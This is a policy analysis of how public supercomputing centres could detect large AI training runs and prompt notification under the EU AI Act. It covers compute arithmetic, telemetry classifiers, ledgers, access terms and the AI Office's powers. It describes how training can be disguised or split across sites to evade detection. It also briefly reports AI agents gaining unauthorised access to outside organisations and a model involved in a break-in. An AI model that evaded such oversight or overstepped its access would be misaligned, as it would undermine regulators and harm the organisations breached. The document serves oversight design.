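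A model trained from scratch needs about 8 million hours under the same assumptions to reach 10^25 FLOP. If the original is a smaller model that the Commission has designated as having systemic risk, 800,000 hours are enough to trigger notification. That is less than two of the large projects that CSCS typically funds, so a centre that looked only for multi-million-hour projects would miss such a run.

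The duties for ordinary general-purpose models can start at much less compute. CSCS's small projects get up to 32,000 GPU-hours, more than the 27,000 in the first row, so a student team could in principle become the provider of a modified model. The team would have to document the modification unless the open-source exemption applied, but it would not have to notify anyone.

A team that modifies a very large model can exceed the Act's compute threshold without becoming a provider under the indicative test. For example, using 1.1×10^25 FLOP to modify Llama 3.1 405B would exceed the threshold, but would be only 29% of the compute used to train the original. The Commission could still reach a different answer, because its underlying question is whether the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk.

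A team that builds on a model trained just below the threshold may also have to notify, even if its own compute is well below the threshold. Suppose the original model took 7.6×10^24 FLOP, so that it is not presumed to have systemic risk, and another team adds 2.6×10^24. The addition is 34% of the original, which makes the team a provider. If the rule on reused weights applies, the new model's total is 1.02×10^25, and the team must notify after using about 2.1 million H100-hours of its own. The guidelines give no example of this case. Under the maximum rule that Erben and colleagues proposed, the team would not have to notify.

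The same job can have different legal effects depending on who submits it. If the original provider fine-tunes its own model, every operation adds to the model's total, but if an unrelated company does the same work, the one-third test applies. The Commission suggests that control over the weights may be an important factor in deciding which case it is. A scheduler's log records the user and the project, but not whose weights the program loaded or on whose behalf the user was working.

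### Can software recognise AI training?

To find a training run that a developer has split between hosts, each host must be able to recognise training on its own machines. Job size is a crude indicator of training. Erben and colleagues suggest that a customer with tens of thousands of accelerators on a fast network for a long period has probably carried out a large training run, but on a public supercomputer a climate simulation might also use hundreds of nodes for days.

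Researchers have therefore trained classifiers, programs that learn from labelled examples how to sort new ones, to recognise AI training from the chips' behaviour. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) recorded nine standard readings from Nvidia GPUs once a second, including power draw, temperature, memory use and busy time. Their 1,404 runs covered nine types of GPU and included AI training, AI inference (running a finished model), physics calculations and cryptocurrency mining. The classifier separated training from everything else with 98.2% accuracy. It needed no access to the user's code or data, but its accuracy fell when they disguised the training as other work.

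The classifier wrongly flagged about 3% of runs that were not training. If a centre ran 100,000 jobs, of which 1,000 were training, the classifier would correctly flag about 990 training jobs and wrongly flag about 3,000 others, so about three in four flags would be wrong. Checking only jobs on 17 or more nodes would remove most of the false alarms and still cover most of the compute.

Two studies used data from working supercomputers, but neither tested whether such data can distinguish AI training from other work, which is what a regulator needs. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge*, collected readings from 3,430 labelled jobs on a cluster with 448 GPUs. From one minute of data, their best classifier identified which of 26 neural-network designs a job was training, with 93% accuracy. The same method reached only 82% when the minute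 came from the start of the job, perhaps because programs look alike while they load data. Every job was AI training, so the study does not show whether the classifier could tell training from, for example, a weather model. *Characterizing Production GPU Workloads using System-wide Telemetry Data* (2025) covers 75,703 jobs run in one month on the US supercomputer Perlmutter. It sorts them by whether computing speed or memory held them back and by the number formats they used. These categories could help a centre choose the right peak performance for an estimate, but they do not identify AI training.

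Power can be measured with equipment that the machine's operator does not control. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 and made 930 five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 non-AI workloads. Their classifier separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for models that were not in its training data.

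Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, tried to detect training from a whole site's power use. In each training step, thousands of chips compute together and then exchange results, so power rises and falls about once a second. They tested their method only on simulated data, where it found at least 96% of training runs, with a false-alarm rate of 1%, using a meter that took at least two readings a second. Other loads with a regular cycle also triggered the detector, which is a serious limitation at a supercomputing centre, where many physics programs advance in regular time steps.

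None of these studies tested a classifier on a run near 10^25 FLOP. Rahman and Tajdari used at most eight GPUs at a time and about 117 GPU-hours in total, whereas a run at the threshold needs millions of GPU-hours. A long run would at least give a classifier many chances to recognise it, and in tests their classifier identified at least 99.6% of the training that used several GPUs.

A more basic problem is that these classifiers divide work into training and inference, while the Commission divides it by contribution to a model. A classifier would label private data generation as inference, although it counts, and the training of a teacher or reward model as training, although it does not. In the invented project, a perfect classifier would correctly label the 0.4 million "eval" hours as inference, but it would also label the 0.9 million "gen" hours that way. Training and inference may also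 become harder to tell apart if their programs come to resemble each other, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026).

Classifiers also do not show which jobs belong to the same run. *LLMPrism* (2025) describes a method for operators that rent out GPUs without knowing what their customers run on them. GPUs in the same training job exchange data with one another and not with GPUs in other jobs, so the method can group GPUs by job from about a minute of network traffic. Slurm logs already list each job's nodes, so the method would be more useful at centres that run AI work through Kubernetes or rent out whole servers. It would still not connect today's job with one that trained the same model last month.

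### Job labels and a ledger for each model

The developer knows the answers to most of the questions about the invented project and could record them when submitting a job. Slurm already has a free-text comment field and a "workload characterisation key", which lets users group jobs within a project. A centre could ask for a permanent identifier for the model, the type of work (such as pre-training, data generation or evaluation), and the saved model the job starts from.

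These labels would resolve the pretrain_v2 question and sort the jobs with meaningless names. The team would have to correct some labels later, because a user who starts a data-generation job may not yet know whether the team will publish the data, and a user who starts a pre-training run can't know whether it will fail. The centre would need to keep the original label, the correction and both dates.

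Users write their own labels, so a label has the same weakness as a job name unless the centre checks it. A job labelled "evaluation" that runs on 512 nodes for three weeks would stand out in the log. For smaller jobs, a centre could use a method like the one Kimpson (2026) tested on a single H200 in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*. The software learns only what permitted work looks like and flags anything else, so it doesn't need examples of every way to disguise a job. In 23.4 hours of recordings, it flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows that contained undeclared training.

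The method depends on complete recordings of the permitted work. When Kimpson left idle periods out of the recordings, the monitor was in alarm 99.97% of the time the chip was idle. When the recordings included training, the monitor could miss hidden training without raising an alarm on permitted work. A supercomputing centre runs new programs every week, so its recordings would often be incomplete. Even with complete recordings, the monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. If that rate held for each chip separately, 4,000 chips would produce about 11,000 false alarms a day.

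A ledger would go further than labels by adding up one model's compute across jobs, projects and sites. Erben and colleagues make the closest existing proposal, which would require providers to record the hardware used in each phase of training, the measured utilisation, the duration, the model's architecture, and the method and assumptions behind the compute estimate. If each entry also gave the centre's job numbers, an outsider could compare it with the scheduler's log.

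The ledger below continues the example of the invented project. The developer has now said that pretrain_v3 started from the weights of pretrain_v2, that the synthetic data will stay private, and that the jobs with meaningless names were tests. It has also disclosed some reinforcement learning on a private cloud. The utilisation figures leave out recomputation.

| Entry | Where | H100-hours | Utilisation | FLOP | Who can confirm it |
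|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| pretrain_v3 | Centre | 5.8 million | 36% | 7.4×10^24 | Centre |
| pretrain_v2 | Centre | 0.9 million | 35% | 1.1×10^24 | Centre, if the launch command names the weights |
| Fine-tuning | Centre | 0.5 million | 25% | 4.5×10^23 | Centre |
| Private synthetic data | Centre | 0.9 million | 10% | 3.2×10^23 | Centre for the hours, developer for the privacy |
| Reinforcement learning | Private cloud | 1.2 million | 20% | 8.5×10^23 | Cloud company |

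The model's total is just over 10^25 FLOP. The centre can confirm about 9.3×10^24 FLOP of that, but it has no records for the entry that takes the model over the threshold.

Meters built into the chips could provide better evidence for such entries. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes "compute accounting", in which a chip tracks its own activity, for example by counting clock cycles, and reports the result in a hard-to-fake form. Both the centre's figures and the cloud company's would then be based on hardware measurements instead of assumed utilisation. Someone would still have to assign each chip's operations to a model.

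## Could the records prompt notification in time?

A developer can complete a ledger like the one above only after the work ends. The duty to notify usually starts earlier, so a centre's records can prompt notification in time only if they reveal a large run before or during it.

### When the two weeks start

Under the current wording of Article 52(1) of the AI Act, a provider must notify the Commission "without delay", and at most two weeks after its model meets the requirement or "it becomes known that it will be met". For a model trained from scratch, the requirement is the 10^25 FLOP threshold. The quotations are from *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke.

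The Act doesn't define when a provider "knows". Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a provider may have to notify before training ends if it can reasonably foresee that the model is likely to cross the threshold. According to a recital in the Act's preamble, large training runs take considerable planning and developers allocate computing resources in advance, so the Commission expects providers to estimate cumulative training compute before the large pre-training run starts. If the estimate is above 10^25 FLOP, the provider should notify within two weeks. If it is below, the provider should track actual and expected compute during training and for the rest of the model's life, and notify if the forecast rises above the threshold.

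An award from a public centre is a dated record of this kind of advance allocation. It helps to establish when the provider could have estimated the number of operations, even if nobody can convert the awarded hours into an exact count.

The notification should give the estimated compute (for example, 2.3×10^25 FLOP) and the method behind it, including any approximations the provider made where it lacked precise information. A provider arguing that its model poses no systemic risk can attach its reasons, and the European Commission strongly advises including details such as the model's architecture, number of parameters and achieved or forecast test results. The Commission says providers must submit all this through EU SEND, a platform for confidential documents.

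A provider gains no legal advantage by failing to notify the Commission. If the Commission designates a model because its provider failed to notify, the duties for models with systemic risk apply from the moment the model met the condition, not from the date of designation, and the provider may also face a fine.

### What a centre sees at each stage

Erben and colleagues identify six "knowledge points" in a model's development. At each successive point, the provider is more certain how much compute it will use. The table shows what a public centre would normally see at each point.

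| Knowledge point | Usual timing | What the provider knows | What the centre sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure planning | 3–12 months before training | Rough model size, maximum available compute | Usually nothing |
| Architectural design | 1–3 months before | Model design, amount of training data | Perhaps an application |
| Scaling experiments | 2–6 weeks before | Compute estimates based on tests | Short jobs on increasing numbers of nodes |
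| Resource commitment | Up to 2 weeks before | Final configuration, committed hardware | The award |
| Training start | Day 0 | Actual speed and hardware use | The first large job |
| Training completion | 2–6 months after the start | Final compute | The full job log |

Erben and colleagues prefer that providers notify regulators when they commit resources to a training run. By then a provider can estimate its compute with high confidence but has not yet used most of it. Notifying months earlier would give regulators more time but a much less certain figure. Notifying after training would give an exact figure, but too late for prevention. Even so, their choice leaves regulators little time to prepare.

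The timing of public access fits this scheme fairly well. In its call for AI research projects, the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking evaluates applications after fixed cut-off dates and gives successful projects six months of access, starting within a month of the cut-off. Computing centre staff are among the experts who judge whether proposals are technically feasible, according to Karasek's *EuroHPC JU Access Calls*. Somebody at the centre may therefore read the plan for a large training run weeks before the first job starts.

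The stages don't always come in the same order on a public machine. EuroHPC offers small allocations for benchmarks and scaling tests, and a team may use one before it applies for the main run. That team would have measured its program's speed before writing the application. Another team might win its hours first and settle the model's design later. The award is the closest match to resource commitment, but it shows only that the team is allowed to use the hours, not that it has decided how.

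Erben and colleagues would also ask for more evidence than the Commission does. Their list includes the number and type of chips for each phase of training, expected utilisation, number format, estimated failure rates, the shortest and longest likely duration, and a timeline with milestones. A team needs to work out much of the hardware information before it can request a sensible number of hours, so it could use the same figures in its notification. The list also includes the model's architecture and the size of its dataset, which the centre may never learn.

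Some training has no single moment of commitment. A developer may keep updating a model for years or add large amounts of reinforcement learning. For continuous training, Erben and colleagues suggest notification when the provider commits to a programme that it expects to exceed the threshold within a set period. On a public machine, such a programme might appear as a series of modest awards. Suppose a team receives four awards of 2.2 million H100-hours for the same model and achieves 35% utilisation:

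4 × 2.2 million × 3.56×10^18 × 0.35 ≈ 1.1×10^25 FLOP

No single award comes near the threshold, so a centre would notice the total only if it added the awards together. This would be easy for successive awards to one project, and harder if the team applied under a new title each time.

### A run on 4,000 chips

Suppose a team trains a model on 4,000 H100-class accelerators, using 16-bit arithmetic and running day and night. At 50% utilisation, the chips perform:

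4,000 × 989×10^12 × 0.5 × 86,400 seconds ≈ 1.71×10^23 FLOP a day

10^25 ÷ 1.71×10^23 ≈ 58.5 days

The run crosses the threshold on day 59 at 50% utilisation, day 84 at 35%, and day 49 at 60%. The two-week notification period would start on these dates at the latest. If the team planned a 90-day run at 50% utilisation, it could foresee before day 1 that the total would be about 1.5×10^25 FLOP, and its notification would be due around the start of training.

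A warning that arrives on day 59 would be too late to be useful. The Commission's margin of error is 30% of the reported estimate, so the true figure can be up to 1.3 times that estimate. This suggests a lower warning level:

10^25 ÷ 1.3 ≈ 7.7×10^24 FLOP

A run below that level cannot have crossed the threshold if the error in its estimate is within the margin. The warning level only shows when somebody should check the estimate more carefully. It doesn't change the legal duty, so a provider whose best estimate is 8×10^24 FLOP, with no expected increase, need not notify.

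| Utilisation | Warning level | Threshold | Days between |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35% | Day 65 | Day 84 | 19 |
| 50% | Day 46 | Day 59 | 13 |
| 60% | Day 38 | Day 49 | 11 |

The table assumes that the centre knows the utilisation. If it has only the scheduler's log, it has to choose a fixed number of hours at which to send the warning. Assuming 50% utilisation, it would send the warning at 4.3 million H100-hours, or after 45 days on 4,000 chips. If the run's true utilisation is 60%, that leaves less than four days before the threshold. If it is 35%, that leaves more than five weeks.

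Assuming 35% would be worse, because the centre would wait for about 6.2 million hours and not send its warning until day 65. A run at 60% would have crossed the threshold on day 49, so even the latest possible deadline, two weeks later, would already have passed.

A centre could avoid late warnings altogether by assuming that the chips run at peak performance. It would then warn a project before it used 2.8 million hours, on about day 29, or half that if the run might use 8-bit arithmetic. Many more harmless projects would receive the warning.

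The calculation also assumes that all 4,000 chips run without a break, but a real project may wait in the queue, lose days to maintenance or use fewer chips for a while. The centre should therefore track accumulated hours instead of scheduling an alert for day 46.

### Warning from the award or from the running total

A centre could send an alert when it awards the hours or when the project has used them. The table compares the two options for six invented projects. Both alerts trigger at 4.3 million H100-hours, regardless of what the project is computing.

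| Project | Hours awarded | Hours used | Compute of the largest model | Alert at the award | Alert from hours used |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model for release, 35% utilisation | 9 million | 9 million | 1.1×10^25 FLOP | Correct | Correct, halfway through |
| Language model, 21% utilisation | 9 million | 8.9 million | 6.7×10^24 FLOP | False alarm | False alarm |
| Language model that the team abandons | 9 million | 2 million | 2.5×10^24 FLOP | False alarm | None |
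| Weather model | 6 million | 6 million | Not general-purpose | False alarm | False alarm |
| Twenty small language models | 5 million | 5 million | 3.1×10^23 FLOP | False alarm | False alarm |
| Language model, finished on a private cloud | 3.5 million | 3.5 million, plus 5.5 million on the cloud | 1.1×10^25 FLOP | Missed | Missed |

Waiting for actual use removes only one of the four false alarms and uses up about half of the first project's training time. Better information helps more. The application should show that one project is a weather model and that another will train twenty small models, so a reviewer could dismiss both at the award. To dismiss the inefficient run, whose figures resemble those of Apertus, a reviewer needs its measured utilisation, which the centre can obtain only once jobs are running. Both alerts miss the project that finishes its model on a cloud unless someone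 asks about computing elsewhere.

False alarms at the award would take little effort to resolve if the alert went only to the project. The alert would be a request for an estimate that the Commission already expects from any provider planning a large run, and the weather modellers could answer it in one line. False alarms would also be rare, because few projects would come near 4.3 million accelerator-hours. The 145 million node-hours that EuroHPC has awarded since 2021 average about 62,000 per project, or roughly 250,000 accelerator-hours if every node had four accelerators.

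The running total is still necessary because plans change. Suppose the team with 4,000 chips first asks for 4 million hours and plans to train for 40 days at 50% utilisation. Its estimate is 6.8×10^24 FLOP, below the warning level, so it doesn't notify. On day 30 it decides to add more data and train until day 65, which would bring the total to 1.1×10^25 FLOP. The two-week notification period starts on day 30, when the team knows it will cross the threshold, and ends on day 44. An alert based on hours used would arrive on about day 45, after the deadline.

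The centre would have an earlier sign, however, because the longer run needs about 6.2 million hours and the team must ask for 2.2 million more. If the centre checked the new total whenever it increased an allocation, it could warn the team in time. If the original award had been 7 million hours, the team would not have needed to ask for more, but the award itself would have set off the alert.

Teams that modify somebody else's model need a lower warning level. If the original model carries systemic risk and its training compute is unknown, the notification duty starts at 3.3×10^24 FLOP, and the same 30% allowance puts the warning at about 2.6×10^24. At 50% utilisation, a project would reach that level after 1.4 million H100-hours, or 15 days on 4,000 chips. To know which level applies, the centre has to ask whether the project will start from an existing model and, if so, which one.

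### Models that nobody has released

The examples so far assume that the developer plans to release its model in the EU. Many teams using public supercomputers don't plan to, or haven't decided, and lawyers disagree about what the law requires of these teams.

Under Article 2(8), the Act does not apply to research, testing or development on a model before its provider places it on the market or puts it into service. The definition of a general-purpose model has a similar exclusion. On a strict reading, nobody could owe a notification during a model's first training run, because the model is not yet on the market. The words "it becomes known that it will be met" would then matter mainly for models that providers keep training after release.

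The Commission reads the duty more broadly, based on the developer's intention. When the obligations took effect in August 2025, it expected notifications from providers that had trained, were training or were planning to train a model with systemic risk "with a view to placing the model on the market". This reading fits better with the wording of Article 52(1) and the recital about planning. Since the Commission's guidelines aren't binding, a provider could still defend the strict reading before the Court of Justice.

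The law firm Weil concludes that the Act generally does not apply to a model that stays inside the organisation, as long as the organisation could supply its products and services without it and its use leaves individuals' rights untouched. Similarly, the Commission treats a model as placed on the market if the developer uses it internally in a way that is essential for serving third parties or that affects people's rights in the EU. A bank that trained a model at an AI factory and used it only to decide on its customers' loans would therefore be a provider.

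Pistillo (2025) goes further in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, arguing that the Act's provisions, taken together, would cover a company whose staff use an internal assistant that no customer sees. A model is of little use until a developer builds it into a system with an interface, tools and permissions. The Act's definition of "putting into service" includes supplying a system "for own use in the Union". Under Recital 97, when a provider builds its own model into its own system and puts that system into service, the model counts as placed on the market.

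A weakness of the argument is that the same recital contains the exception for purely internal processes on which Weil's view rests. Pistillo himself calls the question open. It has become more pressing since July 2026, when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI reported that a research model it used only internally had the broadest confirmed role in the break-in. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, cites the case and warns companies not to assume that the Act doesn't cover models they keep in-house.

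Universities have a separate exemption under Article 2(6), which excludes models that a developer builds and puts into service solely for scientific research and development. Pistillo reads this as covering only models that serve science alone in both their development and their use. He compares the Act with REACH, the EU's chemicals regulation, which separates small-scale scientific research under controlled conditions from research aimed at products. By that analogy, the exemption would cover a model that researchers train with a deliberate flaw to study how it fails, but not work on better training methods for future commercial models.

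The purpose of a large university run is better evidence than its size of whether the exemption applies. The comparison with REACH might suggest that no run of 10^25 FLOP could qualify, since such a run is hardly small-scale. But Pistillo concedes that pure science can be enormous, citing the Large Hadron Collider, and adds that EU data protection law does not use scale to define scientific research.

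Plans for a model can change after training. Suppose a research group uses 2×10^25 FLOP to train a purely scientific model and decides ten months later to offer it commercially. On the Commission's approach, the two-week notification period would presumably start with that decision, although the guidelines don't discuss such a case. The centre's records wouldn't show the decision, because it need not involve running a job. They would still contain the earlier training hours, but the centre could have given a useful prompt only by reminding the group, when awarding the computing time, that a later release could create a duty to notify.

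When a centre alerts a project, it should ask whether the project needs to notify rather than say that it does. The log contains no evidence about whether the model will be released, and the centre has no authority to decide which reading of the Act is right.

### Writing the warning into the access terms

A centre could start sending such alerts voluntarily, but an access agreement could require it to send them and require the project to answer. The current general terms require neither. EuroHPC JU's *Access to EuroHPC Systems* lists three user commitments: acknowledging the machine in publications, taking part in dissemination events and submitting a report after the allocation ends. EuroHPC JU lists the same commitments for the AI factories. Neither list mentions an estimate of training compute or a notification under the AI Act, although individual calls can add conditions.

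The report comes far too late to prompt notification. IZUM, which runs the EuroHPC machine Vega in Slovenia, gives projects three months after an allocation ends to submit it. If the run on 4,000 chips began on the first day of a six-month allocation, the report would be due about seven months after the run crossed the threshold. Access terms can carry a real penalty, though, since a project that fails to report may lose the right to submit future proposals.

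The terms of CINECA (2024), the Italian host of Leonardo, list "Any usage not allowed by the EU AI act" among the unacceptable uses of its machines. This would cover someone who used Leonardo to build a prohibited system. It probably doesn't cover a provider that fails to notify, because the Act allows anyone to train a model with more than 10^25 FLOP, so the use of the machine would not itself be a breach.

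One option is for new terms to make the centre responsible for warning the project, both when the hours are awarded and as they accumulate. This duty would belong in the agreement between EuroHPC and the organisation hosting the machine. A draft agreement for mid-range machines by EuroHPC JU (2022) already has a clause on accounting for access time, and a duty to compare the hours with a warning level could be added next to it.

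The other would make the project show what it has done. A clause might read:

> If the hours awarded for a model plus hours used for it elsewhere total more than 4.3 million H100-equivalent hours, the project will within two weeks give the centre either proof that the provider has notified the European Commission or a signed statement explaining why no notification is due.

The clause needs its second option so that weather modellers, exempt scientists and teams with low measured utilisation can explain themselves without sending the Commission a pointless notification. It refers to "the provider" because the principal investigator who signs the agreement may work for a different organisation from the one that will release the model. The centre needs proof of submission but not a copy of the notification, which may contain confidential details of the model.

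The signed statement is harder to evade than a warning, because a project can ignore an email from the centre but would have to lie in writing to hide a planned release or a second computing site. The centre could rarely check the answer, but if the Commission later found the model, the statement would show what the project had said and when.

The centre could give the clause some force by releasing the hours in instalments. A first instalment of 2.8 million H100-hours would last 4,000 chips about 29 days and is not enough for a 16-bit run to reach 10^25 FLOP, even at peak performance. The project would have to submit its proof or statement before receiving the rest. Two weeks fits easily within the 29 days, so the condition would not delay a team that met the legal deadline.

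If only one centre adopted such a clause, teams might apply elsewhere. Conditions common to all EuroHPC calls would avoid this, though they would not automatically cover the computing time that participating countries allocate under their own rules.

These conditions could be written for the gigafactories before the machines exist. Under EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026), consortia will build and run the sites, and public bodies will buy computing time from them. The call opened in July 2026 and lists deadlines in December 2026 and February 2027.

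Their size would shorten training runs, however. The sites are planned to have between 25,000 and 100,000 H100-equivalents. At 50% utilisation, 25,000 chips would take a little over nine days to perform 10^25 FLOP, and 100,000 would take less than two and a half. A provider could legally notify two weeks after committing its resources, when the run was already over. An alert from the running total would leave it only hours to respond. On machines of that size, the award is the only record early enough to prompt a notification before training ends, and the access terms would have to require the proof or the signed statement before the first large job.

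## Would public records give the AI Office a check that private cloud reporting lacks?

A supercomputing centre can warn its users about the notification duty without any new law. Passing their usage records to the AI Office is harder, because the AI Act gives the European Commission powers over the companies that provide models but contains almost nothing about the organisations that own the machines.

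### Whom can the AI Office ask?

The AI Office has sole authority to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026). Its main way of getting information is Article 91 (European Commission, *Article 91*), which allows the Commission to ask "the provider of the general-purpose AI model concerned" for its technical documentation, or for anything else it needs to assess the provider's compliance. The request must state its purpose, a deadline and the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. The provider or its representative must reply. The Act's scientific panel can ask the Commission to send a request, but only to a provider.

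A supercomputing centre that only hosts a training run is not a provider, so the AI Office cannot use Article 91 to demand its job log. The same is true of a commercial cloud company. A centre would have to hand over its log only if it were also the provider.

The Commission's power to evaluate models does not fill this gap. The European Commission's *Article 92* lets officials test a model through an API or examine its source code. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) also lets them demand access to the model's weights and to "the infrastructure used for hosting" it. But a developer may train its model on one machine and host it on another, and the duty to give access falls on the model's provider. An evaluation would also show what the model can do, not how many computing hours went into training it.

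Article 75a, which the July 2026 amendment added, allows inspections in which officials may enter business premises, copy data, question staff and seal records. But according to the European Commission's *Article 75*, these powers cover only certain AI systems, chiefly those a company builds on its own model, such as a chatbot from the developer of the underlying model. Inspectors may enter only the premises of an "operator", which in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 75a* means a provider, product manufacturer, deployer, authorised representative, importer or distributor. This excludes companies that supply only computing time. A centre whose staff use someone else's chatbot is a deployer, but the AI Office's exclusive powers extend to deployers only if they also provide the system or belong to the same corporate group as its provider.

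The broadest wording is in *Article 89* of the AI Act (artificialintelligenceact.eu), which lets the AI Office take "the necessary actions" to monitor providers' compliance. The AI Office could cite it when asking a centre for help, but the centre would have no duty to answer. EU law on online platforms is stricter, because Article 67 of the Digital Services Act lets the Commission demand information not only from the platforms but also from other businesses that may know about a suspected infringement. Adding a similar sentence to Article 91 of the AI Act would cover cloud companies and probably public centres.

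Without such a sentence, the AI Office can still get a centre's records through the provider. It can ask the provider to list every machine and project account it used and to export the job records, which project members can do themselves. It can also ask the provider to let the centre confirm that the export is complete. A provider that leaves out an account risks a fine for giving incomplete information. This method works equally well for commercial clouds, since customers can download their bills.

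To make a request, the AI Office must already know which provider to ask. This is a weakness because a centre's log would be most valuable when a developer has notified nobody, and the Office would then have no known provider to ask.

### Volunteering the records

A centre could also send its records without being asked. The Commission's procedural rules allow outsiders to volunteer documents, and they protect any business secrets these contain. But anyone who submits documents accepts that the Commission may show them to the company under investigation. The company would see a version without the business secrets, while named outside lawyers and technical experts could normally read the full text under a secrecy agreement. A centre that depends on its users' goodwill might hesitate to supply evidence on those terms.

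The Commission is drafting similar rules for its cases about AI systems. In its *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on AI Office Enforcement Proceedings* (November 2026), the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, asks for stronger protection of third parties who provide information. The same concern applies to a centre that reports on a model.

McNeil (2026) reports in *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* that the Commission has launched a confidential whistleblower tool for technology workers. An engineer at a centre who suspected that a project was hiding a large run could use it. Unlike a regular report, this depends on one person noticing the run and being willing to act.

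### What does public ownership change?

EuroHPC owns the largest machines in its network, including LUMI, Leonardo and JUPITER, and a national centre runs each one under a hosting agreement. The Commission represents the EU on EuroHPC's governing board, alongside the participating countries. The AI Office is part of the Commission, so the Commission both helps govern these public machines and enforces the rules on models trained on them.

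This does not entitle the AI Office to read the job logs. The host keeps those, while EuroHPC holds the award records and any usage totals that the hosting agreement requires the host to send. Commission officials on the board receive these totals to manage a funding programme. If they passed the totals to colleagues investigating a company, the company could object that the Commission had collected the data for a different purpose.

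Public ownership does make it easier to introduce a reporting rule. To make cloud companies report, the EU would need new legislation or each company's agreement. EuroHPC could add a reporting condition to its own access terms, and teams that objected could decline the computing time. Each project would then know from the start that the AI Office might see its total usage, which would largely answer the objection that the records were collected for another purpose.

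The condition would not cover national machines such as Alps and Jean Zay, which were used to train Apertus, BLOOM and Lucie. France, or the bodies that allocate time on its machines, would have to adopt a separate condition for Jean Zay, and EU bodies cannot impose one on Alps because it belongs to a Swiss university.

Some of the evidence is already public. Jülich has published the size of individual awards, and the organisers of the competition on JUPITER announced a pool of about 15 million GPU-hours. If one team used the whole pool for a single model, at the 32% utilisation implied by the published figures for Apertus, the result would be:

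15 million × 3.56×10^18 × 0.32 ≈ 1.7×10^25 FLOP

AI Office staff would need no special power to read such announcements and write to the winners. Cloud companies usually keep their contracts with AI developers confidential unless one of the parties wants publicity.

### Confidentiality and personal data

*Article 78* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires the Commission and everyone else involved in applying the Act to respect the confidentiality of what they obtain, including trade secrets, business information and source code. *Recital 167* (European Commission) adds public and national security interests. These provisions limit what the AI Office may do with a centre's data, but they do not authorise the centre to hand the data over. Whether it may do so depends on its contract with its users and on national law.

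The total accelerator-hours in a usage record reveal roughly how much a company is spending on a model and when it might finish. Job names, launch commands and file locations can reveal far more, such as the model's name, the datasets and the methods the team is trying. A start-up at an AI factory would probably mind disclosing these details more than the total. If its model is above 10^25 FLOP, it must give the Commission a compute estimate anyway, but if the model is well below the threshold, a report from the centre would give the AI Office information it could otherwise get only by asking the provider.

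The log also contains personal data, because each entry names the user who submitted the job. The amended Article 2(7), published on EUR-Lex, confirms that EU data protection law applies to personal data processed in connection with the Act. A centre would need a lawful reason to disclose the names and should disclose no more than the purpose requires.

A centre can avoid most data protection problems by reporting totals for each organisation. A report that "organisation X used 8.9 million H100-hours between March and June" names no individual. A project code can still point to one person if the project has only one investigator, but few projects of that size do. If the AI Office later needs records of individual jobs, the centre can replace the user names with codes before sending them. A company's total is not personal data, so contracts and trade secrets are a bigger obstacle than data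 protection law.

### The first requests and the staff who send them

The AI Office sent its first formal requests to model providers on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its enforcement powers took effect. Mätzler, whose firm represents providers in the EU, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the requests were titled "Simple request for information" and that providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions. He concludes that the AI Office now expects providers to have checked whether their models meet the criteria for systemic risk, which include the compute threshold.

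Press reports of the Commission's questions to AI companies do not mention training compute. According to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, the Commission asked some leading developers how they prevent theft of their models, how much access they give outside evaluators, how they respond to outside safety recommendations, and how they monitor use after release. It also asked more than 30 companies about copyright. A Commission spokesman quoted in The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) said the letters mostly concerned safety and copyright. These questions are about companies and models the Commission already knows, so they would not uncover a large run that no provider had notified.

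The Commission does not always accept what companies volunteer. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic Over Agents* (2026), citing Euronews, reports that the AI Office found the two companies' voluntary documents insufficient and sent formal requests. The requests followed incidents that summer in which the companies' AI agents gained unauthorised access to outside organisations. The AI Office could also question a provider's compute estimate, but it would need figures from another source to check it against.

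The AI Office has a small staff for this task. Citing a parliamentary answer, Pisonero Hernández reports in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* that the office had more than 140 employees, including over 40 in its safety unit, before the enforcement powers took effect. McNeil reports that the Commission then added 38 people to monitor AI companies. If all of them joined the safety unit, it would have about 80 people to evaluate models, follow up incidents and check documentation for companies around the world.

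Few public projects use millions of accelerator-hours, so reports from public centres would add little to the AI Office's workload. Reports from clouds could add a great deal, because a customer running a finished model to answer users' questions can use as many hours as one training a new model. An alert based only on hours would therefore produce many irrelevant reports, and the AI Office would need the clouds to separate training from other work before they reported.

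### What commercial clouds could report

Heim and colleagues argue that companies that supply computing power could act as intermediaries between AI developers and regulators, much as banks must verify customers' identities and keep records, and airlines keep passenger records and sometimes refuse boarding. A cloud company could secure the models on its machines, record use, verify what customers declare and, in some cases, cut off customers who break the rules. One reason to involve cloud companies is that regulators otherwise rely on AI companies' reports about themselves, and AI companies have a growing incentive to hide unwelcome facts.

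The basic data come from billing. Suppose a cloud company's invoices show that a customer rented 512 servers, each with eight H100s, for 60 days:

512 × 8 × 24 × 60 ≈ 5.9 million accelerator-hours

At 50% utilisation in 16-bit arithmetic, that comes to about 1.05×10^25 FLOP. A public centre would get the same result from its job log, with the same uncertainty about utilisation.

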